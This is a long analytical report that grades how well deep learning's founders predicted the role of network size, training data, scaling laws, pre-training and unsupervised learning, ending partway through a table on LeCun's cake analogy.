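# How the Technical Predictions of Deep Learning's Founders Turned Out

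## Which claims are being scored, and by what rules?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, machine translation, image generators and speech recognition all use it. Researchers built the first simple learning networks in the 1950s, abandoned them at the end of the 1960s, returned to them in the 1980s and mostly gave up on them again in the late 1990s. The lasting revival began in late 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. In the following years, the people behind the revival made many public claims about which network designs would last, how to spread training over many machines, what data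 the networks needed and how much they would improve with size. Most of those claims are now about ten years old, which is old enough to check.

Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio appear on every list of the field's founders. They won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in March 2019, and Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, reported that people already called them the godfathers of deep learning. Sutskever is a fourth founder because he was one of the three people who produced the 2012 result, which LeCun, as quoted in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, called the key event of the deep learning revolution. He became research director of OpenAI when it opened in 2015, and he left unusually explicit written forecasts from that year. A wider circle also made datable claims: Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on recurrent networks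 in Switzerland; Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind; Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean, who helped start Google's deep learning group; and Krizhevsky, Ian Goodfellow and Alex Graves.

Agreement among the four founders is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be, because they did not form their opinions separately. According to Communications of the ACM, LeCun was a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory and then worked alongside Bengio at Bell Labs. Sutskever joined Hinton's group as a second-year undergraduate. LeCun has said that when he and Hinton met in 1985, they could finish each other's sentences.

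### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or connection strengths. The input, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by connection strengths, adds up the products, applies a simple step (such as replacing every negative sum with zero) and passes the results on. One such round is a layer, and a network with many layers is deep. In a 2015 podcast interview, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever explained that changing the connections changes the network's behaviour, so learning is a question of which connections are best.

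Training starts from random parameters. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far its output lies from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every parameter w, how much the loss would change if w changed slightly. That quantity is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

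w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the computer averages the gradient over a small group of examples, called a minibatch, before each step. A long run repeats this cycle over millions or even trillions of examples, and the network improves a little at a time, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes. As Sutskever said in the same interview, no theorem showed that the method should succeed on large networks, and its success was an empirical fact.

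Later arguments depend on what the training examples look like. In supervised learning, people have labelled each example with the right answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. In self-supervised learning there are no labels. The trainer hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and the network learns to predict it. During the 2010s researchers usually called this unsupervised learning, a broader term that also covered clustering and other ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, so it can be hard to tie a 2015 forecast about "unsupervised learning" to one technique. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher, as it might when learning a game.

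### Where the claims come from

Five records from 2014 and 2015 contain most of the founders' forecasts, and the wording is much more reliable in some records than in others.

The earliest is Sutskever's December 2014 talk at the conference now called NeurIPS, where he presented *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, a machine translation paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The slides record his claims. Ten years later the conference gave the paper its Test of Time award, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) listed a presentation for 13 December 2024. Sutskever used it to show his old slides again and grade them, and he marked some of them wrong. That is rare and creditable, but he chose the slides and graded them himself. He also had this opportunity because the paper had succeeded, and a conference would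 not invite someone back to review a forgotten talk.

Within weeks of the original talk, Sutskever wrote a guest essay, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, for the blog of Yisong Yue, a machine learning researcher at Caltech. Its closing lines give his opinion of unsupervised learning "as of 8 Jan 2015". The essay is the best single source for any of the four, because he wrote it himself, at length, for readers who wanted to use the methods, and he gave reasons. He also hedged in places, admitting for instance that nobody could tell in advance whether a deep network would solve a given problem, and a fair reading has to include the hedges as well as the slogans.

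LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published their review article "Deep Learning" in *Nature* in 2015 (*Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists it at volume 521, pages 436 to 444). All three authors and the journal's editors approved every sentence, so misquotation is not a concern. But joint authorship hides disagreement, so a sentence that all three could sign may be milder than what any one of them believed.

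*Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (Cho, 2015) is the least reliable record of exact wording. It covers a one-hour panel on the future of the field that ended the deep learning workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2015. The panellists were Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis, Schmidhuber, Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield and Kevin Murphy of Google. Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers, had no notepad, so he took notes on a paper he was supposed to be reviewing and wrote them up on the plane home. He warned readers that almost everything inside quotation marks was a paraphrase. He took no notes during the audience's questions because he was carrying the microphone. After Schmidhuber read the post, Cho rephrased one answer at his request and printed an email in which Schmidhuber denied having said "Nothing to worry at all!"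 about AI. Cho printed no corrections from the other panellists, which may mean that he had them right or only that they did not read the post. A claim that rests on these notes alone can be judged only on its general drift.

At the end of 2015 the events company RE•WORK (2015) asked speakers from its conferences what developments to expect in deep learning over the next five years. It printed twelve answers from thirteen people, among them Sutskever, Goodfellow and Graves, in their own words. Every answer therefore has the same deadline, the end of 2020. RE•WORK printed the dull answers along with the bold ones, so they are a better sample of what people in the field expected than a collection of famous quotations. But it asked only its own speakers, who had good reason to be enthusiastic, and none of the answers came from Hinton, LeCun or Bengio.

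### What counts as a bet

In this report, a bet is any public, datable claim about what would work or happen in AI, whether or not anyone staked money on it. The clearest bets are forecasts, such as the RE•WORK answers.

Practical advice is harder to classify, and Sutskever's essay mixes it with predictions. It gives thirteen tips for people training networks, between its argument and its closing look at the future. A starting learning rate of 0.1 is a setting for the networks of the day, so he should not lose marks because later engineers chose other values. But he also says that learning is completely impossible without a large, well-labelled set of examples, and he presents this as a general truth, which later practice could contradict. Advice of that sort counts as a bet on direction and method, with no date to mark.

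Researchers also made bets through the work they chose. LeCun told Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that in the years before 2012 he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng all worked on the idea that a deep network needed unsupervised training, layer by layer, before backpropagation could do anything useful with it. Years of work are better evidence of what someone believed than a remark on a panel, since they take far more effort. But they are poor evidence of exactly what the person claimed, and careers change course for reasons unrelated to belief. LeCun left neural networks in the mid-1990s and spent about five years on compressing scanned documents. He explained that AT&T had split up, the engineers who turned his networks into cheque readers had gone to a different company, and the project had dissolved. Without that explanation, his move could be mistaken for a bet against neural networks.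 To infer a bet from someone's work, we therefore need the researcher's own account of what the work was for.

### The wager between Jackel and Vapnik

The field's most clearly defined bet predates the revival, and neither party was one of the four founders. Larry Jackel headed the adaptive systems research department at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* describes how researchers there trained and tested neural networks on thousands of handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. Vladimir Vapnik worked in the same group and was the leading proponent of a rival method, the support vector machine. Such a machine classifies a new case by its similarity to stored training examples and learns only one layer of weights for combining those similarities. It could not build layers of representation as a deep network does, but it had a much better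 mathematical theory.

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik put their disagreement in writing. Hinton showed the document and read out its terms in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture in his 2012 online course. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets, where "understand" meant having a theory with stated conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

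Both lost, and Hinton told his students so. No such theory had arrived by 2000, and in 2015 Sutskever was still telling interviewers that none existed. Vapnik's prediction failed before its deadline. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) records that in 2003 a network trained with backpropagation set a new record on MNIST, the standard test of reading handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.4 per cent.

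The wager is a good model because an outsider can settle it. Each half names an outcome, a technique and a year, and the two men agreed in advance who would win in one awkward case. Most importantly, each had an opponent who knew the same experiments and expected the opposite, so neither was predicting something that everyone took for granted. The wager's weakness was that Vapnik said "nobody", so one research group was enough to beat him. He was close to right about the general mood. Schmidhuber writes in his survey that methods such as Vapnik's dominated pattern recognition in the decade around 2000, and LeCun remembers neural networks becoming "the topic of mockery". If Vapnik had bet that most of his colleagues would give up on neural networks by 2005, he would probably have won.

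### Marks and verdicts

Hardly any bet from the 2010s is that tidy, so it helps to mark direction, method and timing separately. Direction is what would happen, method is the technique that would bring it about, and timing is the date by which it would happen. If a bet names no method or no date, that part is left unmarked. All undated bets are checked as of December 2026. The marks are then combined into a verdict.

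| Verdict | When a bet earns it |
|---|---|
| Held | The predicted thing happened, by the method named and by the date given, if there were any |
| Held in part | It happened by another method, or late, or only some of it happened |
| Failed | It did not happen, or the opposite did |
| Open | The date has not yet come, or the evidence is still divided |
| Cannot be scored | The wording is too loose, or the record too poor, for any outcome to count against it |

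"Held in part" is a lenient verdict. A prediction that came true in forty years instead of five gets the same verdict as one that was off by a few months, so the timing mark has to be shown beside it.

Forecasters normally use something more exact. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that is now standard wherever people predict events:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

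N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A forecast of 90 per cent adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

To use this formula, a scorer needs a probability for every forecast, and almost none of the founders gave one. No answer in the RE•WORK survey contains a probability. In his essay, Sutskever says that a large, deep network with enough labelled data will "probably" solve the problem. If "probably" meant 60 per cent, a success adds 0.16 to the sum and a failure 0.36. If it meant 95 per cent, a success adds 0.0025 and a failure about 0.90. The score would therefore depend on which number the scorer chose. The omission is not new. A 1972 survey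 asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found no sign that it had asked how confident they were. The formula also needs a complete list of someone's forecasts, including the forgotten ones, and no such list exists for the 2010s.

### How the marking can go wrong

Even the simpler marks can be wrong, mostly in the founders' favour, and hindsight is the most common cause. The Interconnects commentator who annotated Sutskever's 2015 interview was "taken aback by how correct he was", and suggested that the later success of the Transformer, a network design from 2017, might not have surprised Sutskever, while admitting that this was a stretch. Marks can only be given for what someone actually said, and Sutskever had said nothing like this.

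Vague wording also helps the forecaster. Sutskever told RE•WORK to expect "substantial advances" in unsupervised learning, and it is hard to imagine five years of research that would have proved him wrong. In the same survey, Goodfellow predicted that neural networks would generate short videos within five years, which is specific enough to check.

People tend to remember the most striking quotations, and sometimes misremember them. Muehlhauser went back to the originals of the best-known early AI forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, is notorious for predicting in 1960 that machines could do any human job within twenty years. In the same passage, he said he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with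 average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. These quotations made the pioneers look more foolish than they were. Selective quotation probably makes the founders of deep learning look better than they were, because their field succeeded and admirers do most of the quoting. The remedy in either case is to find the first full text and, where one exists, a source such as the RE•WORK survey, which collected answers before anyone knew which would look good.

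Forecasters also change their deadlines. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Revising a forecast is legitimate, but scoring only the latest version would let a forecaster postpone failure indefinitely. This report therefore uses the date in the earliest recorded statement and treats each revision as a new prediction.

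### One claim from start to finish

At the ICML panel, Schmidhuber said that neural networks would not suffer another "winter", a period in which money and researchers leave the field, as they had before. His answer shows how the rules apply.

Schmidhuber was not satisfied with Cho's original version, so this report scores the email Schmidhuber sent afterwards. In it he argued that the laws of physics force computer hardware to become more like a brain, with densely packed processors joined by many short wires and few long ones. He said such hardware suits recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own results back in. He therefore expected recurrent networks to become even more important and saw "no new NN winter in sight". This is a forecast with no practical advice. Its direction is that no winter comes, its method is recurrent networks on brain-like hardware,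 and it has no date.

He was right about the direction. LeCun told Mitchell that in 2012 the main computer vision conference would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it would not accept one that did not. By then Google, Facebook and Baidu were hiring the field's leading researchers. In the same recent interview, LeCun complained that large language models are "sucking the air out of the room", which people would be unlikely to say during an AI winter. He was less accurate about the method. He was partly right about hardware, since chip makers did move towards stacking memory in layers close to the processor, but the boom in language AI relied on Transformers, which do not use recurrence. His timing is not scored, and the overall verdict is "held in part".

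Schmidhuber's forecast was also a safe one. According to Cho, all six panellists expected no winter, so Schmidhuber had no opponent like Vapnik. Hassabis made the same forecast, but because he thought researchers now knew what had caused the earlier winters and had become better at not overpromising. Scoring only whether the forecast was right would give both men the same credit despite their different reasoning.

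## Was it true that a big enough network with enough data was bound to succeed?

On the closing slide of his December 2014 talk, Sutskever claimed that for anyone who trained a very big neural network on a large dataset, "success is guaranteed". This was his boldest claim of the period, and it had opponents. Two years earlier, he, Krizhevsky and Hinton had made a milder claim in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), where they wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". GPUs are the graphics chips they used to train their network.

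Sutskever's guarantee of success was much harder to defend than a prediction of better results. To support it, he needed to show that a network capable of the task existed, that training would find it, and that it would then work on examples it wasn't trained on.

### The 0.1-second argument

In a January 2015 essay, Sutskever used the speed of the brain to argue that a capable network exists.

1. A human neuron fires no more than about 100 times a second.
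2. In 0.1 seconds, then, it can fire about ten times at most.
3. So whatever a person can do in 0.1 seconds, the brain does in about ten steps, with a huge number of neurons working side by side at each step.
4. One layer of an artificial network can do the work of one such step.
5. So a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds, if its connections have the right values.

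People can recognise an object, a face or an emotion in a fraction of a second, so the conclusion applies to many tasks. Sutskever added that even one person with an uncanny skill at some split-second task would be strong evidence that a network could learn it too. He also argued that the network might have to be large, but not exponentially large, because the brain isn't.

The firing rate in step 1 is a rough measurement, since some neurons fire several hundred times a second. Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic. Step 4 is a hypothesis that Sutskever called plausible but "not scientific fact", because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London later tested the comparison in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron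 from the cortex, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. If one firing of a real neuron corresponds to five to eight artificial layers, ten firings correspond to 50 to 80.

Sutskever himself went beyond ten layers in the same essay, noting that the best object recognition networks already had 20 to 25 and suggesting a giant one with 50. The number ten came largely from practice. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on talks that he and Jeff Dean gave while both worked at Google, explains that eight to ten layers worked well at the time, though there was little theory to explain why. Both men were confident that large ten-layer networks, given enough training data, could match people at any perception task that people can do in 0.1 seconds, and both admitted that the excitement rested on experimental results.

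At the end of 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He won the ImageNet contest with networks of up to 152 layers and an error rate of about 3.6 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher, had an error rate of about 5.1 per cent when he tested himself on the same images. So a large network could match a person at naming objects, but the winning one was fifteen times as deep as the argument required. The argument's "anything" was also too strong, because in 2013 Christian Szegedy, Sutskever and colleagues had found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a network misname an object that people recognise at a glance.

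### Would training find the right network?

The 0.1-second argument concerns only whether suitable connection strengths exist, not whether gradient descent will find them. Sutskever conceded in the interview that Interconnects transcribed that he had no proof it would. That concession is hard to reconcile with a slide on which he had guaranteed success shortly before.

Sutskever attributed earlier failures to the size of the network's starting values. Researchers had long believed that a network with ten hidden layers could not learn from a random start, and their experiments supported this. A signal passes through a new set of random connections at every layer, and if those are too small, it shrinks each time. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. The output then has almost no relation to the input, so gradient descent cannot improve the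 network. With larger, carefully chosen starting values, the same algorithm worked.

However, Sutskever's essay also contains a counterexample to the guarantee. He tried to train a network on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Training succeeded for strings of 25 and 29 bits but never for 31. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure, since a computer can generate as many examples as needed. His explanation was that networks learn the most obvious correlations between input and output first and then work up to harder ones, and parity has no obvious correlations. He said only that he had failed, and that others might succeed with longer strings.

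Parity is an artificial problem that few people need a neural network to solve, but it shows that success depends on the problem as well as on size and data. In the essay, Sutskever accordingly wrote "probably" where the slide had "guaranteed". He thought people could often predict success, but only where a network had already solved a similar problem.

### The parameter-counting argument

A network overfits when it memorises its training examples without learning a general pattern, and so fails on new ones. Sutskever's argument that enough data prevents overfitting starts from a 1984 theorem he credited to the theoretical computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Suppose that learning means choosing one function from a finite list of H functions. A bad function can do well on the training examples by luck, but the chance of that shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Once the number of examples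 is larger than log H by a constant factor, it is unlikely that any function on the list does much better in training than on new cases.

A neural network fits this description because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a network has N parameters of 32 bits each, 32N bits describe it completely, so there are at most 2^(32N) different networks of that design, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32N. Sutskever concluded that a network will not overfit much once it has more than 32N training examples, or a small multiple of 4N if only four bits of each parameter matter.

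The constant factor is larger than he implied. A standard form of the theorem gives the number of examples m needed to keep the gap between training error and test error below ε:

m ≥ ln H / (2ε²)

The small extra term for the desired confidence hardly matters at this scale. With H = 2^(32N), ln H is about 22N, so m must be about 1,100N to guarantee a gap of under ten percentage points. With 32N examples, the formula guarantees only a gap below about 59 points, which is too weak to be useful.

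AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network that started the revival, fell far short of even the loose version of the condition. It had 60 million parameters, so it needed 1.92 billion training examples. It had 1.2 million, too few by a factor of 1,600. Even counting only four bits per parameter, it had too few by a factor of 200. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used shifted and mirrored crops of each image, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, to about 2.5 billion examples. But they pointed out that these examples were highly interdependent, and the theorem assumes independent ones.

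They reported substantial overfitting when they left out either the extra copies or dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. With both in place, their entry reached an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Meeting the 32N condition, with the right constant, is therefore sufficient to limit overfitting, but it is not necessary. Sutskever overlooked this difference when he concluded that "we need" a training set with enough information to specify all the network's connections, since his own network had succeeded without one.

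In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised the labels even though there was no pattern to learn. When trained on real labels, the same networks did well on new photographs. Since the number of parameters was the same in both cases, it cannot explain why the networks generalised.

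### Scaling laws

By 2017 researchers had begun to measure what Sutskever had argued for in general terms. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained networks on larger and larger portions of several datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) they reported that error followed a power law:

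error ≈ α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and the exponent β lay between about −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so a team could measure a few small networks and extend the line to predict how a large one would perform.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues then measured language models at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss L fell with the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C:

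L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050)

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Each formula holds when the other quantities are not the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The lines stayed straight over many orders of magnitude, which was good news for anyone planning a larger model.

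Kaplan's team also advised spending most of any extra compute (C) on a larger model, with the number of parameters (N) growing as C^0.73. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. That ratio is close to the rule of thumb in Gradient Flow's report, about one training case per parameter, and far below 32.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the earlier result partly to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,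 on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget.

The leading laboratories had thus been building networks too big for their data. Sutskever had named both a very big network and a large dataset on his slide, and Chinchilla's results supported that combination, though he had given no ratio between them. The 20 is close to his 32 only by coincidence, because Hoffmann's team were asking how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, while Sutskever was asking how to rule out memorising.

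### Will pre-training end?

Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is the most direct test of the 2014 bet. In his December 2024 talk grading his old slides, Sutskever said that someone charitable could argue that the "guaranteed" slide had come true. He then said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but data does not, since there is only one internet.

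He had been moving in that direction for some time. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* in April 2023, he explained that early scaling had been quick because companies could reassign data centres they already owned to a single training run, whereas building new ones takes years. He said larger networks would "of course" be better but costly, and he expected progress from improvements in many other parts of the technology. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research would lead again from 2026, give or take a few years. He thought training at a hundred times the current scale would make a difference but would not transform what the systems could do.

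A year later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and his essay opens with a claim close to the 2014 bet, that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from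 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. This small improvement in prediction came with a large gain in ability, which helps to explain why the small exponents in the scaling laws never deterred the laboratories.

The curve bends in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

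Sutskever gave his 2024 talk in the middle of that flat stretch. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist until earlier that year, so he had probably seen part of it from inside the company. His claim was a good description of 2023 to 2025, but it has so far been wrong as a forecast.

The curve may not be reliable. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of held-out material from its own codebase, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can shift the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. The curve also doesn't show whether size caused the recent fall in loss. Raschka, who reads the figures as proof that pre-training never hit a wall, would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of date. A fall caused by larger training runs would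 support the 2014 bet much more strongly than one caused by better data or methods.

### How much came from size?

Jared Kaplan, by then chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gave a partial answer in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the company's largest ones may have used more.

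This is a striking admission from Kaplan, whose name is on the best-known scaling law, and other measurements support it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) takes several comparisons from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024. That was about when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and in the middle of the period when OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat.

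Better data mattered as well. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the resulting models, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the ratio may be different at the frontier. Still, the finding weakens Sutskever's reason for expecting an end, that there is only one internet, because researchers have kept finding more to collect from it and better ways to filter it.

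Compute still matters, because laboratories need it to discover the better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling research compute speeds progress by about 37 per cent if labour stays the same. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Some of this spending pays for serving customers. So more chips are still valuable, but size in Sutskever's 2014 sense, meaning a bigger network and more examples, explains less of the recent progress than it did of the progress up to GPT-4.

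### How brave was the bet, and could it have failed?

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) recalls that his support for scaling put him on the fringe in 2008, and that Bengio advised him around that time to invent algorithms instead. Ng was convinced by a graph that Adam Coates and Honglak Lee made in his Stanford group, which showed several kinds of model becoming more accurate as they grew. He presented it in 2010 and made scaling the first goal of Google's deep learning team. Ng wrote this account fourteen years after the graph, when scaling had already succeeded, and it doesn't include Bengio's side. Bengio's advice was not foolish, since a successful demonstration on the scale of AlexNet was still four years away.

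By the time of Sutskever's slide, the risk was much smaller. AlexNet had won two years earlier, and Google was paying for the work. In their 2015 *Nature* review, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expected more successes because deep learning could easily take advantage of more computation and data. Sutskever differed from them mainly in using the word "guaranteed".

The bet is hard to test because "very big" had no number attached. The translation network Sutskever was presenting had 384 million parameters, about 1/450 as many as GPT-3. If a network failed, a believer could reply that it was too small. Sutskever partly addressed this problem in his essay. He wrote that any method, even one that stores every possible answer, will solve any problem given exponentially many examples, and that such a result is worthless "in our limited physical universe". He was claiming that a "large but not huge" network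 would be enough, and the brain, with roughly 100 trillion connections, gave an upper limit.

This version of the claim could have turned out false. Networks approaching the size of the brain might still have been unable to recognise objects or follow speech, or the loss might have stopped falling long before networks got that large. Neither happened. GPT-3 could write fluent prose with less than a five-hundredth as many connections as the brain, and the scaling curves did not flatten.

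The laws were far less useful for predicting what a model could do at each level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that on the next part of the curve, he expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Sutskever had made a similar admission in 2015.

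Read literally, the guarantee was false when he made it, since his own parity experiment contradicted it. The marks below apply to the reasoned version in the essay. Only the claim from 2025 had a date, so the others have no mark for timing.

| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips and bigger datasets will improve results (AlexNet paper, 2012) | Right | Right, though better designs did some of the work | None given | Held |
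| A large ten-layer network can do whatever a person does in 0.1 seconds (2014–15) | Mostly right for perception | Wrong about ten layers | None given | Held in part |
| A very big network with a large dataset will succeed (2014–15) | Right for most problems people cared about | Partly right: reinforcement learning and better data were also needed | None given | Held in part |
| Training needs enough data to specify every connection (2015) | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Failed |
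| Pre-training as we know it will end (2024) | Not so far | Data has not yet run out | None given | Open |
| Research takes over from scaling (2025) | Right that methods now matter more | Partly right: spending on compute is still climbing | 2026, give or take a few years | Held in part |

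## Were they right about what networks would learn from?

Sutskever's recipe required a large labelled dataset. At the end of his January 2015 essay, he called unsupervised learning "completely mysterious and incomprehensible". But in their *Nature* review that May, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) expected it to become "far more important in the longer term", because people and animals discover how the world is structured by observing it, without being told the name of every object.

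The two camps agreed that supervised learning worked better at the time. In a 2015 interview reproduced in *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems* (2015), LeCun said that unsupervised techniques now worked, but that anyone could beat them by collecting more labelled data. He said this was why companies used only supervised learning, but added, "it won't be that way in the future."

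Supervised learning aims for a low error on new examples, but Sutskever admitted in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* that he could not state a goal for learning without labels. He still expected progress in unsupervised learning to bring an "explosion of new applications", and he was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses". Roland Memisevic, a deep learning researcher, told RE•WORK that in spring 2015 Sutskever had suggested that the standard method of the day, training networks to reconstruct their own inputs, might be a mistake. Memisevic argued with him and later admitted that Sutskever might be right.

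Sutskever was closer to the explanation than he realised. His 2014 translation network produced French one word at a time, predicting each word from the English sentence and the French words so far. Without the English sentence, it would simply be a network that predicts the next word of a text, which can be trained without labels. The *Nature* review also noted that recurrent networks had become very good at predicting the next word, but did not connect this with its forecast about unsupervised learning.

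### The cake

LeCun gave the forecast its best-known form at the NIPS conference in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In the talk's abstract, *Predictive Learning*, he described learning from raw, unlabelled "images, videos and text" as the challenge of "the next several years".

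The comparison is based on how much information each example gives the network. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about ten bits. LeCun's slides from the following month, *A Path to AI* (2017), gave figures for all three parts of the cake.

| Part of the cake | What the network predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|
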